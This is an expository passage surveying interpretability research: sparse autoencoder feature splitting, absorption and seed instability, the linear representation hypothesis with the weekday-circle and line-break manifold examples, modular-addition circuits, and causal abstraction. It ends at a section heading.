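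Small dictionaries summarise some of what larger ones capture and leave some of it out altogether. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these 657 was a latent for the phrase "make sure". When it was active, reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs for the smallest autoencoder and 0.29 higher for the larger one.

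To test whether latents can be broken down, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. It had 2,304 units to reconstruct 49,152 directions, and used about four units for each. The direction for a latent that fired on Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The researchers also gave the language model GPT-4o mini descriptions of the units that made up one latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

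This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are at least partly compounds, but the pieces may not be the network's basic units. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the arrows, and it too was trained to be sparse, so its units could also be compounds. Leask and colleagues did not claim to have found canonical units, and were unsure whether any exist.

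### Absorption

Splitting leaves latents that a researcher can recognise, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible problem, in which a latent seems to stand for a general property but does not fire on some clear examples of it.

The researchers first produced the effect with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They chose four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space as the features and trained an autoencoder with four latents on sums of them. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only when another was present, as "short" occurs only when "starts with S" is true. The latent for the general feature now fired only when the specific feature was absent, and the latent for the specific feature had a direction that combined the two.

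As with the blue square, the sparsity penalty on the word "short" would be 1 + 1 = 2 with two separate latents, and is 1.41 with a combined one. But here the autoencoder had exactly as many latents as there were features, so choosing the right size did not prevent the error.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using an autoencoder from Gemma Scope. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 out of 1, which means that it fired on most words that start with S and that most of the words it fired on start with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell that word. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. That latent's arrow pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's arrow, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally did, so it contributed a similar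 amount in that direction.

The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated latents one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than ablating any other. When they removed the "starts with S" part of that latent's vector beforehand, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction on this word, even though the latent that a researcher would have named "starts with S" was inactive.

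The researchers reported absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other teams had released. Absorption may be one reason Anthropic's latents for brain science and tourist attractions missed so many relevant passages. It is also stronger evidence than splitting against treating latents as the network's own features, because the researchers had separately located a direction that the model used and could compare the latent with it. However, first letters are an unusually well-defined property, and the same comparison would be hard to make for "neuroscience".

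### Training again from a different starting point

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a value called the seed. If the latents were the network's own units, changing the seed should have little effect on which latents the autoencoder learns.

In an early test, Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different seeds and an autoencoder on each. They paired each latent with the one in the other autoencoder whose activity over the same text was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' neurons. The researchers took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

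Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, made the test easier to pass in one way, by using a single model, and stricter in another, by comparing the latents' arrows. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order. Only the seed differed. They then paired the latents one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible, and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two arrows of length one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.)

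Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, only 30 per cent were. Training more autoencoders on the small model reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine of them, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these looked meaningful, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew, though one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries approached a single ideal set.

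The count depends on how researchers match latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* lists four things they could compare, which are directions, patterns of activity, effects on the output and verbal descriptions, and warns that these comparisons can give different results. In an extreme example from Bricken and colleagues, a latent in each of their two models fired on references to the journal *PLOS One*. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, and both predicted the full stop that came next. But their effects on the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated, because their effects on all the other tokens were mostly noise.

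The most detailed study of random seeds is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, and calculated how often each latent of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only the decoder directions. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

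The unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Switching them off also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off stable latents, even when the researchers switched off four times as many to make up for the difference in frequency. So the 10 per cent figure overstates how much of the model's activity looks different from one run to the next.

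Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, although individual unstable directions rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Different sets of directions can cover the same region, and each run seemed to produce a different set. One would expect this if the network represents some things with several dimensions rather than a single direction.

To check that the explanation could work, the researchers built artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs placed those features in fairly similar regions. In GPT-2, the region was much larger than a plane and took up around 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions by their measure, so some overlap between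 runs is unsurprising. The researchers did not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

Longer training did not remove the instability. The unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made more difference, as Gerasimov and colleagues' results for dictionaries of the same size show:

| Type of autoencoder | Latents active at once | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
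|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the summed penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The original design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. Its stability also doesn't show that the latents are right. Chanin and colleagues used this design in their artificial example, and absorption lowers its loss, so training favors the same mistake in every run.

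### Interpretable latents in a random network

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well people or language models can describe its latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained autoencoders on the activations of the original and randomized models.

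For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents. A language model read examples of text on which a latent fired and wrote a description. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were ones on which the latent had fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version scored higher, in line with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

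Even in a random network, a given word starts out as the same vector every time it appears, so its activations have something in common that an autoencoder can find. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe correctly, which helps explain the result. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector at every appearance, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found that latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens and, unlike those from trained networks, did not become more general in later layers.

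A description with a high score therefore predicts when a latent fires, but the network may not have learned anything corresponding to it. Comparing latents across seeds is a better test of whether it did. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions could still score highly.

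### Useful without being unique

Several recent papers accept that a sparse autoencoder does not find the one correct list of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the autoencoder's latents are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) says the evidence supports the existence of a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but not of a unique set of concepts.

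Many researchers reply that they don't need a unique list. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call the latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. For example, an unexpected base64 latent led Bricken and colleagues to suspect that their model distinguished encoded text from other base64. They checked what the latent responded to by decoding the strings, so it would not have mattered if a dictionary trained from another seed had lacked that latent.

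The reply works less well for the more ambitious goal of listing all of a model's features, which some researchers had hoped to use to establish, for instance, that the model would never lie. That would require a complete list, and a single dictionary leaves out interpretable latents that appear in dictionaries trained with other sizes and seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues made a dictionary more reproducible, though not complete, by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, the new dictionary rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

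Most published uses are of the modest kind. Google's Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Outside researchers can use Gemma Scope 2 to inspect a model's representations and trace how they connect to its behaviour, including by building circuits from latents. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a guide for a general audience, presents autoencoders as a way to map a model's features and steer its answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses them to analyse large collections of text, for example to look for biases in training data. Analysts can check such a finding by reading the texts, so it does not depend on whether the latents are the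 model's own units.

Monitoring a model for deception or bias is riskier because, as Chanin and colleagues warned, a latent with gaps might miss the cases that matter. Their results suggest that researchers who already know what they are looking for could train a simple classifier on labelled examples instead. They did this for each first letter, and none of the Gemma Scope autoencoders had latents that matched the classifier's accuracy. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* argues for using autoencoders where nobody yet knows what to label.

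## Whether a feature must be a single straight direction

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations as a sum of vectors, each with a fixed direction. Using one to search for features makes sense only if networks store features as such directions, a claim researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known challenge to this hypothesis is that several language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

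### The hypothesis in two strengths

Elhage and colleagues wrote the hypothesis as a formula in their paper on toy models. Each feature has its own arrow *W* and, on a given input, a value *x* for how strongly it is present:

activation = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

If the arrow for "French" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the arrow for "question" is (0, 0, 1), a passage with a value of 2 for French and 0.5 for question has the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), which is each arrow multiplied by its value and then added together. Only this multiplying and adding has to be linear. The network can use any calculation to detect that the text is French.

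Elhage and colleagues had reasons to expect features to be straight directions. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear functions, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step. Earlier researchers had also found that sums such as "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen" hold for word vectors. These are good reasons to expect a network to store many things linearly, but they don't show that it stores everything that way.

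In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the evidence for the weak form was considerable and the strong form much more speculative. Each new direction that researchers find supports the weak form but adds little support for the strong one, because a search for directions will not find features of any other kind.

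The strong form matters to anyone who hopes to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. Smith doubted that such a list could be complete, because a system can have knowledge that no part of it represents. For example, a chess program might always move its knights correctly by using a collection of heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule.

### The weekday circle

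Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, challenged a different part of the hypothesis, the assumption that each feature is one-dimensional. They defined a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. A two-dimensional feature assigns two numbers. Two unrelated one-dimensional features could also be combined to fit this definition, so the researchers needed a test to distinguish such pairs from genuine two-dimensional features.

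"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are its example of independent parts. Its example of parts that are never active together is dog breeds, with one dimension per breed. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

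Seven evenly spaced points on a circle pass this test. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). The two coordinates are not independent, since a first coordinate of 1 means the second must be 0. They are not alternatives either, because both are non-zero for six of the seven days. Real activations are messier, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible a feature is. For the days of the week, the two coordinates shared 0.95 bits of information even under the rotation that separated them best. The researchers acknowledged that where to draw the line is partly a matter of judgement.

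They found the circles by grouping autoencoder latents with similar directions, then rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The open model Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 143 of 144 month problems and 29 of 49 weekday problems, Mistral 7B solved 125 and 31, and GPT-2 solved 10 and 8. GPT-2 has the circles too, so having them is not enough to solve the problems reliably.

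The researchers then changed the starting day inside the two better models. They trained a linear map from the activation at a word such as "Monday" to a point on the circle, moved that point to another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. When they tried points throughout the plane, both inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. The intervention also worked with the plane that the autoencoder had found without labels. At layer 8, the new answer outscored the old one by an average of 2.0 with that plane, compared with 2.6 with a map trained for the purpose.

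This is strong evidence that the circle encodes the starting day. Engels and colleagues also called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but that now looks wrong for at least one model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B computes which month is six months after August. The model represents August on a circle, but it adds in base ten, using the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and converts the result back into a month in late layers. Moving a point on the circle changes the input to the addition, so the earlier interventions would have succeeded whether or not the model adds by moving around the circle.

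The circle may come from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026) observed that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces a circle in models that learn word vectors, and found that their predictions matched large language models. The geometry persisted even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries and used it to explain a sphere that language models form from celestial objects. A regular shape in activation space is therefore weak evidence about how a model computes.

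### Olah's revision

An earlier version of the Engels paper had already led Chris Olah, an author of the toy-model paper, to reconsider the hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Olah wrote that the 2022 definition had run two claims together. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two things:

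- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their separate contributions.
- Intensity as scaling: a stronger or weaker version of a feature is the same vector made longer or shorter.

Olah used "linear" to mean only that features add and scale, not that each feature has a single dimension. Most interpretability work can carry on with small changes if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but researchers would have to rethink basic matters, such as how to read a network's weights, if features don't add and scale.

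Under the revised definition, the weekday circle can be a single linear feature. If Tuesday's vector doubles from (0.62, 0.78) to (1.24, 1.56), it must still represent Tuesday, only more strongly. Each point on the circle lies on a ray from zero, and the circle shrinks to zero as the feature weakens. Olah calls such a shape a feature manifold (a manifold is a smooth curve or surface). Engels and colleagues noticed something similar in their data, where another dimension tracked intensity and set the circle's radius, and they suggested that the whole structure was really a cone.

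Adding other features must not change the day. If "past tense" has the perpendicular vector (0, 0, 1), a past Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78, 1), and the first two numbers still represent Tuesday. The revision would rule out a network in which doubling Tuesday's vector turned it into Wednesday. It would also rule out one in which the past tense rotated the circle, so that the same point meant Tuesday in one sentence and Friday in another.

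The addition rule applies to different features and works badly for two values of the same feature. Monday plus Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which is Tuesday's vector made 1.25 times as long. If the seven days are seven features, the formula still holds, but a network that added their vectors could not distinguish "Monday and Wednesday" from a stronger "Tuesday". The same vectors don't cause this problem if the weekday is one feature that takes one value at a time.

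Olah conceded that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but proposed continuity as a reason to prefer the multidimensional description. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between days have meaning, and describing the days of the week as one curved feature is more natural than describing them as seven straight ones.

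### What lies between Tuesday and Wednesday

Engels and colleagues tried a test of this kind. In Mistral 7B, "very early on" a given day moved the activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" moved it towards the next. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences in the model's output than straight-line distances did (0.99 against 0.89 for days of the week, and 0.89 against 0.53 for months).

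Both results seemed to show a continuous circle until Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the tests with controls. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days, and found that 99.8 per cent of the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, early and late hours shifted the day's position in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

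The researchers also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount along the part of the early–late difference outside the plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not in the plane.

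Gupta and colleagues found that the smooth steering Wurgaft and colleagues saw was due to the choice of layer. Wurgaft's team intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where a gradual change in the activation translates almost directly into a gradual change in the answer. When Gupta's team steered at layer 2 on the same prompts, the output changed in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly between days. They also mapped how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28, and found seven regions where the effect was weak, extending inwards and outwards from the days like spokes. Earlier work had found such regions around activations that occur in normal use. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why these regions form, and that the days of the week may be unusually likely to look discrete because they are seven separate things.

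By Olah's own test, the most famous multidimensional feature is thus closer to seven rays that happen to be arranged in a circle. But the rays do scale as the revision requires. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved activations inwards along one day's ray rather than around the circle towards the other day. For days two apart, an even split reduced the average radius from 0.56 to 0.43, but the angle stayed about as close to the nearest ray as before, so the model did not represent an even split between Monday and Wednesday as Tuesday.

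### A curve with 150 values

A better example of a curved feature is a quantity with many more values, the number of characters since the last line break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the character count, though it receives only tokens.

A linear readout accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in this count, but the model did not represent the count along a single direction. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variation. Ablating those six dimensions substantially hurt the model's performance only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another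 count, within the same six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would not work. First, to keep 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line, the model would need very long vectors for the highest counts, and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors, would squeeze them together again. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention heads compare things by taking dot products. On a straight line, the dot product multiplies the two numbers, so it keeps growing as the count rises and does not signal when the line of text is nearly full. With a curve, a head can rotate one set of vectors to match the other when only a few characters remain, and the researchers found heads that do this.

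Ten sparse latents also describe the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with about two active at a time. The researchers treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The curve is simpler, but they could draw it only because they already knew what quantity to look for. A continuous representation is also more plausible here than for weekdays, because readouts trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters and so could not reliably separate neighbouring counts.

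### Could any observation refute it?

A sceptic might say that the hypothesis has survived by being redefined. Researchers found a circle where it predicted lines, and one of the people who proposed it then said that it had always allowed circles. The original paper lends support to this objection, since Elhage and colleagues conceded that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". They added that even representations built to be non-linear can be redescribed as linear ones with more exotic features. A counterexample therefore needs a list of features that both sides accept beforehand, and no such list exists for a language model.

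The charge is partly fair, because researchers still use "linear representation hypothesis" for different claims. Engels and colleagues now agree that their circles are linear in Olah's sense. Barez and colleagues define the hypothesis in terms of single directions, cite the circles among the counterexamples, and conclude that it is a useful approximation rather than a universal law. Readers of a 2026 paper therefore can't assume that "linear representation" includes circles.

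But the 2022 paper had already referred readers to an appendix on multidimensional features, which Olah says the team promised and failed to publish, so the redefinition was not simply a response to unwelcome findings. The circle is also consistent with the original formula because, as Engels and colleagues point out, a sum of multidimensional features can always be rewritten as a sum of one-dimensional ones. This makes their version of the hypothesis the stricter of the two. The circle's two coordinates can be treated as two features, but they are odd features, since neither means anything without the other.

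Olah defended the change on principle, citing Lakatos again: "Definitions can and should change and be fluid in research." Olah was not at all confident that the new definition would last either, but argued that imperfect theories can still be productive. That is reasonable as long as each new definition rules something out, as this one does. The best-known example has since failed the continuity test Olah proposed.

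One violation occurs in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and carries a single vector forward. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks of several sizes to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. They expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions. To test this, they randomly chose about half the positions and replaced the contents of all their sets at once with those from another sequence. The swaps produced the intended sequence 91 per cent of the time in networks with 512 units and every time with 1,024, but never with 48 or 64, even though these small networks did the task nearly perfectly.

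The small networks store a symbol's position as the length of its vector. As a simplified example, suppose each symbol's vector is scaled down ten times more than the one before. The sequence "b, d" is then *b* + 0.1*d*, and "d, b" is *d* + 0.1*b*. The symbol "b" has the same direction in both, and only its length shows whether it came first or second. A shorter *b* therefore means a later "b", whereas under intensity as scaling it would mean a fainter one. When the researchers replaced symbols by adding vectors of the right size for each position, they got the intended sequence 83 to 87 per cent of the time in the two smallest networks.

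Even this can be redescribed to fit the formula. If each symbol has one feature whose digits record where it occurs, so that a symbol in first and third place has the value 1.01, the vector is exactly a sum of values times arrows. But the only reason to choose these features is to save the formula, and the task suggests a better list. To repeat a sequence, a network must store which symbol came at each position, so any reasonable list includes "the symbol in second place". By that list, the small networks are counterexamples to the claim that all neural networks represent everything linearly. They are much weaker evidence about large language models, because they are tiny and have a different design, and because the larger networks in the same experiment did use separate directions.

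The same approach would work for a transformer. Researchers would have to agree on a variable that the task requires, then show either that the model stores the variable's value in the length of a vector, or that some unrelated feature changes which direction stands for which value. Gupta and colleagues came close to running the second test. They took thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. The surrounding text moved all seven days' positions a long way, but mostly together. After they subtracted the shared shift, the scatter around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and the days kept their orientation. This is roughly what composition as addition predicts. A circle that turned with the context would have been evidence against it.

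Olah also considered a third requirement, that a later layer can approximately recover a feature's intensity with a linear function, but was not confident that it belonged in the definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) showed that this requirement would make the hypothesis considerably stronger. If at most *k* features are active at once, the number of dimensions a network needs grows roughly in proportion to *k* when it can use any method to recover them from their sum, but nearly in proportion to *k*² when it must read each one with a dot product. A model could therefore store features by addition and still fail the third requirement, so adding that requirement would give critics another way to prove the hypothesis wrong.

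## Feature as a variable in the network's computation

Elhage and colleagues likened interpretability to recovering source code from a compiled program. The comparison suggests another sense of "feature", as a quantity that the network's algorithm works with, like a variable in a program. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature in this sense as a node in a causal graph, a diagram of an algorithm in which arrows show which quantities determine which others. Each node has an input side, the rule that sets its value, and an output side, the effect of that value on the result.

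A variable need not match anything a person could point to in the input. Lewis Smith's example is a loop counter. A program that doubles a number ten times has to keep count of the doublings. The count doesn't depend on the number or appear in the answer, but the program needs it to stop at the right point. If a network contained such a counter, a sparse autoencoder might well learn a latent for it. But a researcher who read the passages on which the latent fired would find nothing in common among them, and would probably call the latent uninterpretable. Smith saw no reason why a transformer could not contain variables like this. Language models do seem to track an item's place in a list, but that place, unlike the loop counter, is a property of the text.

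Smith found a milder version of the problem in small Pythia models. Several latents seemed to carry information about whether a noun was singular or plural while the model processed a relative clause. The passages on which these latents were most active suggested more specific meanings, so names based on those passages would not have described what the latents did in that computation.

### Addition on a clock face

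The clearest examples of features in this sense come from small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59. The network takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and scores every possible answer *c*.

These networks learn to treat numbers as angles. Multiplying *a* by a suitable constant *k* turns it into an angle that comes back to its starting point after 59 steps. The network represents the two numbers by cos(*ka*), sin(*ka*), cos(*kb*) and sin(*kb*), for a handful of different values of *k*, called frequencies. To add the numbers, it has to add the angles:

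cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*ka*) cos(*kb*) − sin(*ka*) sin(*kb*)

A similar formula gives the sine. The last layer can then score each candidate answer *c* as cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct. Some wrong answers score close to 1 at one frequency but low at others, so adding the scores for several frequencies separates the correct answer more clearly from the wrong ones.

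The middle step is difficult because the formula requires the MLP to multiply two changing quantities together, but an MLP can compute only weighted sums and ReLUs.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network of this kind and worked out which quantities went into the MLP and which came out. They then ran it on every pair of numbers and confirmed that its outputs fitted the formula. A clock with 59 hours has only 3,481 pairs, so a check like this is conclusive. However, the check treats the MLP as a table of inputs and outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) judged that this approach provides no understanding of how the MLP works inside.

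After studying other toy networks, one member of the original team suggested that the MLP multiplies by using squares:

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. Weighted sums can produce *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, and a few ReLUs can approximate a square with straight segments. For example, ReLU(*x*) + 2 ReLU(*x* − 1) equals *x*² when *x* is 0, 1 or 2, and is linear between those points. The idea was plausible because an MLP can do every part of this calculation, but it was only a hypothesis.

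Yip and colleagues found something else. They studied a variant in which the attention heads always give the two numbers equal weight, so the MLP receives their average:

(cos(*ka*) + cos(*kb*))/2 = cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2)

The second factor contains the sum of the two numbers, but at half the angle the network needs, so this MLP has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues had already shown, again by trying every input, that it does this, but they had not shown how.

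The answer lay in how the 512 neurons divide up the work. Nearly every neuron operates mainly at one frequency and has its own offset, φ. Leaving aside the first factor, which scales all the neurons at a given frequency alike, a neuron's activation is ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)]. It adds to the score of answer *c* in proportion to cos(*kc* + 2φ), so its output offset is twice its input offset. The offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up a function's values at many evenly spaced points is a standard way to estimate the area under its curve, and the area in this case is

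∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, and each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the exact integral by only 3 to 5 per cent. They also used the weights to prove an upper limit on the error without running the network on every input. The limit was loose, at 48 to 70 per cent, but they counted anything below 100 per cent as informative. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Among those 100, the errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies. The integral therefore explains most, but not all, of these networks well.

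The scores still did not quite fit. When cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2) is close to zero, the MLP's signal should almost vanish, but the network still answered correctly. A formula that included this factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 98 per cent for one that left it out. The researchers traced the difference to a weak second frequency in most neurons. This frequency is twice the main one and helps the correct answer most when the main signal is weakest.

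In all three accounts, the network's variables include sines and cosines of angles. The accounts differ in how the MLP gets from its input variables to its output variables. If the MLP used squares, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* would be variables too. If it estimates an integral, each neuron contributes only one rectangle to the estimate, and there is little point in naming it separately. Researchers took nearly two years to get from the first account to the third, even though the network had only one layer and they could test every possible input. No one can test a language model on every input, and the features that researchers can most confidently call a network's own variables still come from toy networks like this one.

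### Testing a variable by swapping its value

Outside such toy cases, researchers need a way to test whether a network uses a proposed variable. The most developed approach uses causal abstraction, a formal relation in which a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a complex one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects. The objects within each pair are either the same or different, and the person has to say whether this relation is the same for both pairs. A simple algorithm for the task computes an intermediate variable for each pair, recording whether its objects are the same, and then compares the two variables.

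To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher first matches each variable to a part of the network. Suppose the first input is a pair of circles and a pair of stars, and the second is a circle paired with a square and a star paired with a moon. The right answer is "yes" both times, since both pairs match in the first input and neither matches in the second. The researcher then takes the part that supposedly represents the first pair's relation and copies its activations from the second run into the first. With the same swap in the algorithm, the first pair is "different" and the second is "same", so the answer should be "no". If the network also outputs "no", an answer neither input would produce by itself, that is good evidence that the part represents the first pair's relation separately from the second's. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often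 the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

This method is activation patching with a prediction of the result. The hard part is alignment, which means matching variables to parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which two neurons together represent the first pair's relation. One computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and the other ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), so they are equal only when the two objects are the same. Variables seldom match neurons this clearly in trained networks. In earlier work on a network trained for this task, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the variables to separate groups of neurons, but they succeeded after rotating the layer's coordinates.

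They found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the researcher rotates the activations from both runs, swaps the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Some researchers also allow maps that stretch the space. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, allows any invertible linear map. The more freedom the map has, the more likely training is to find some match.

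### When every network passes

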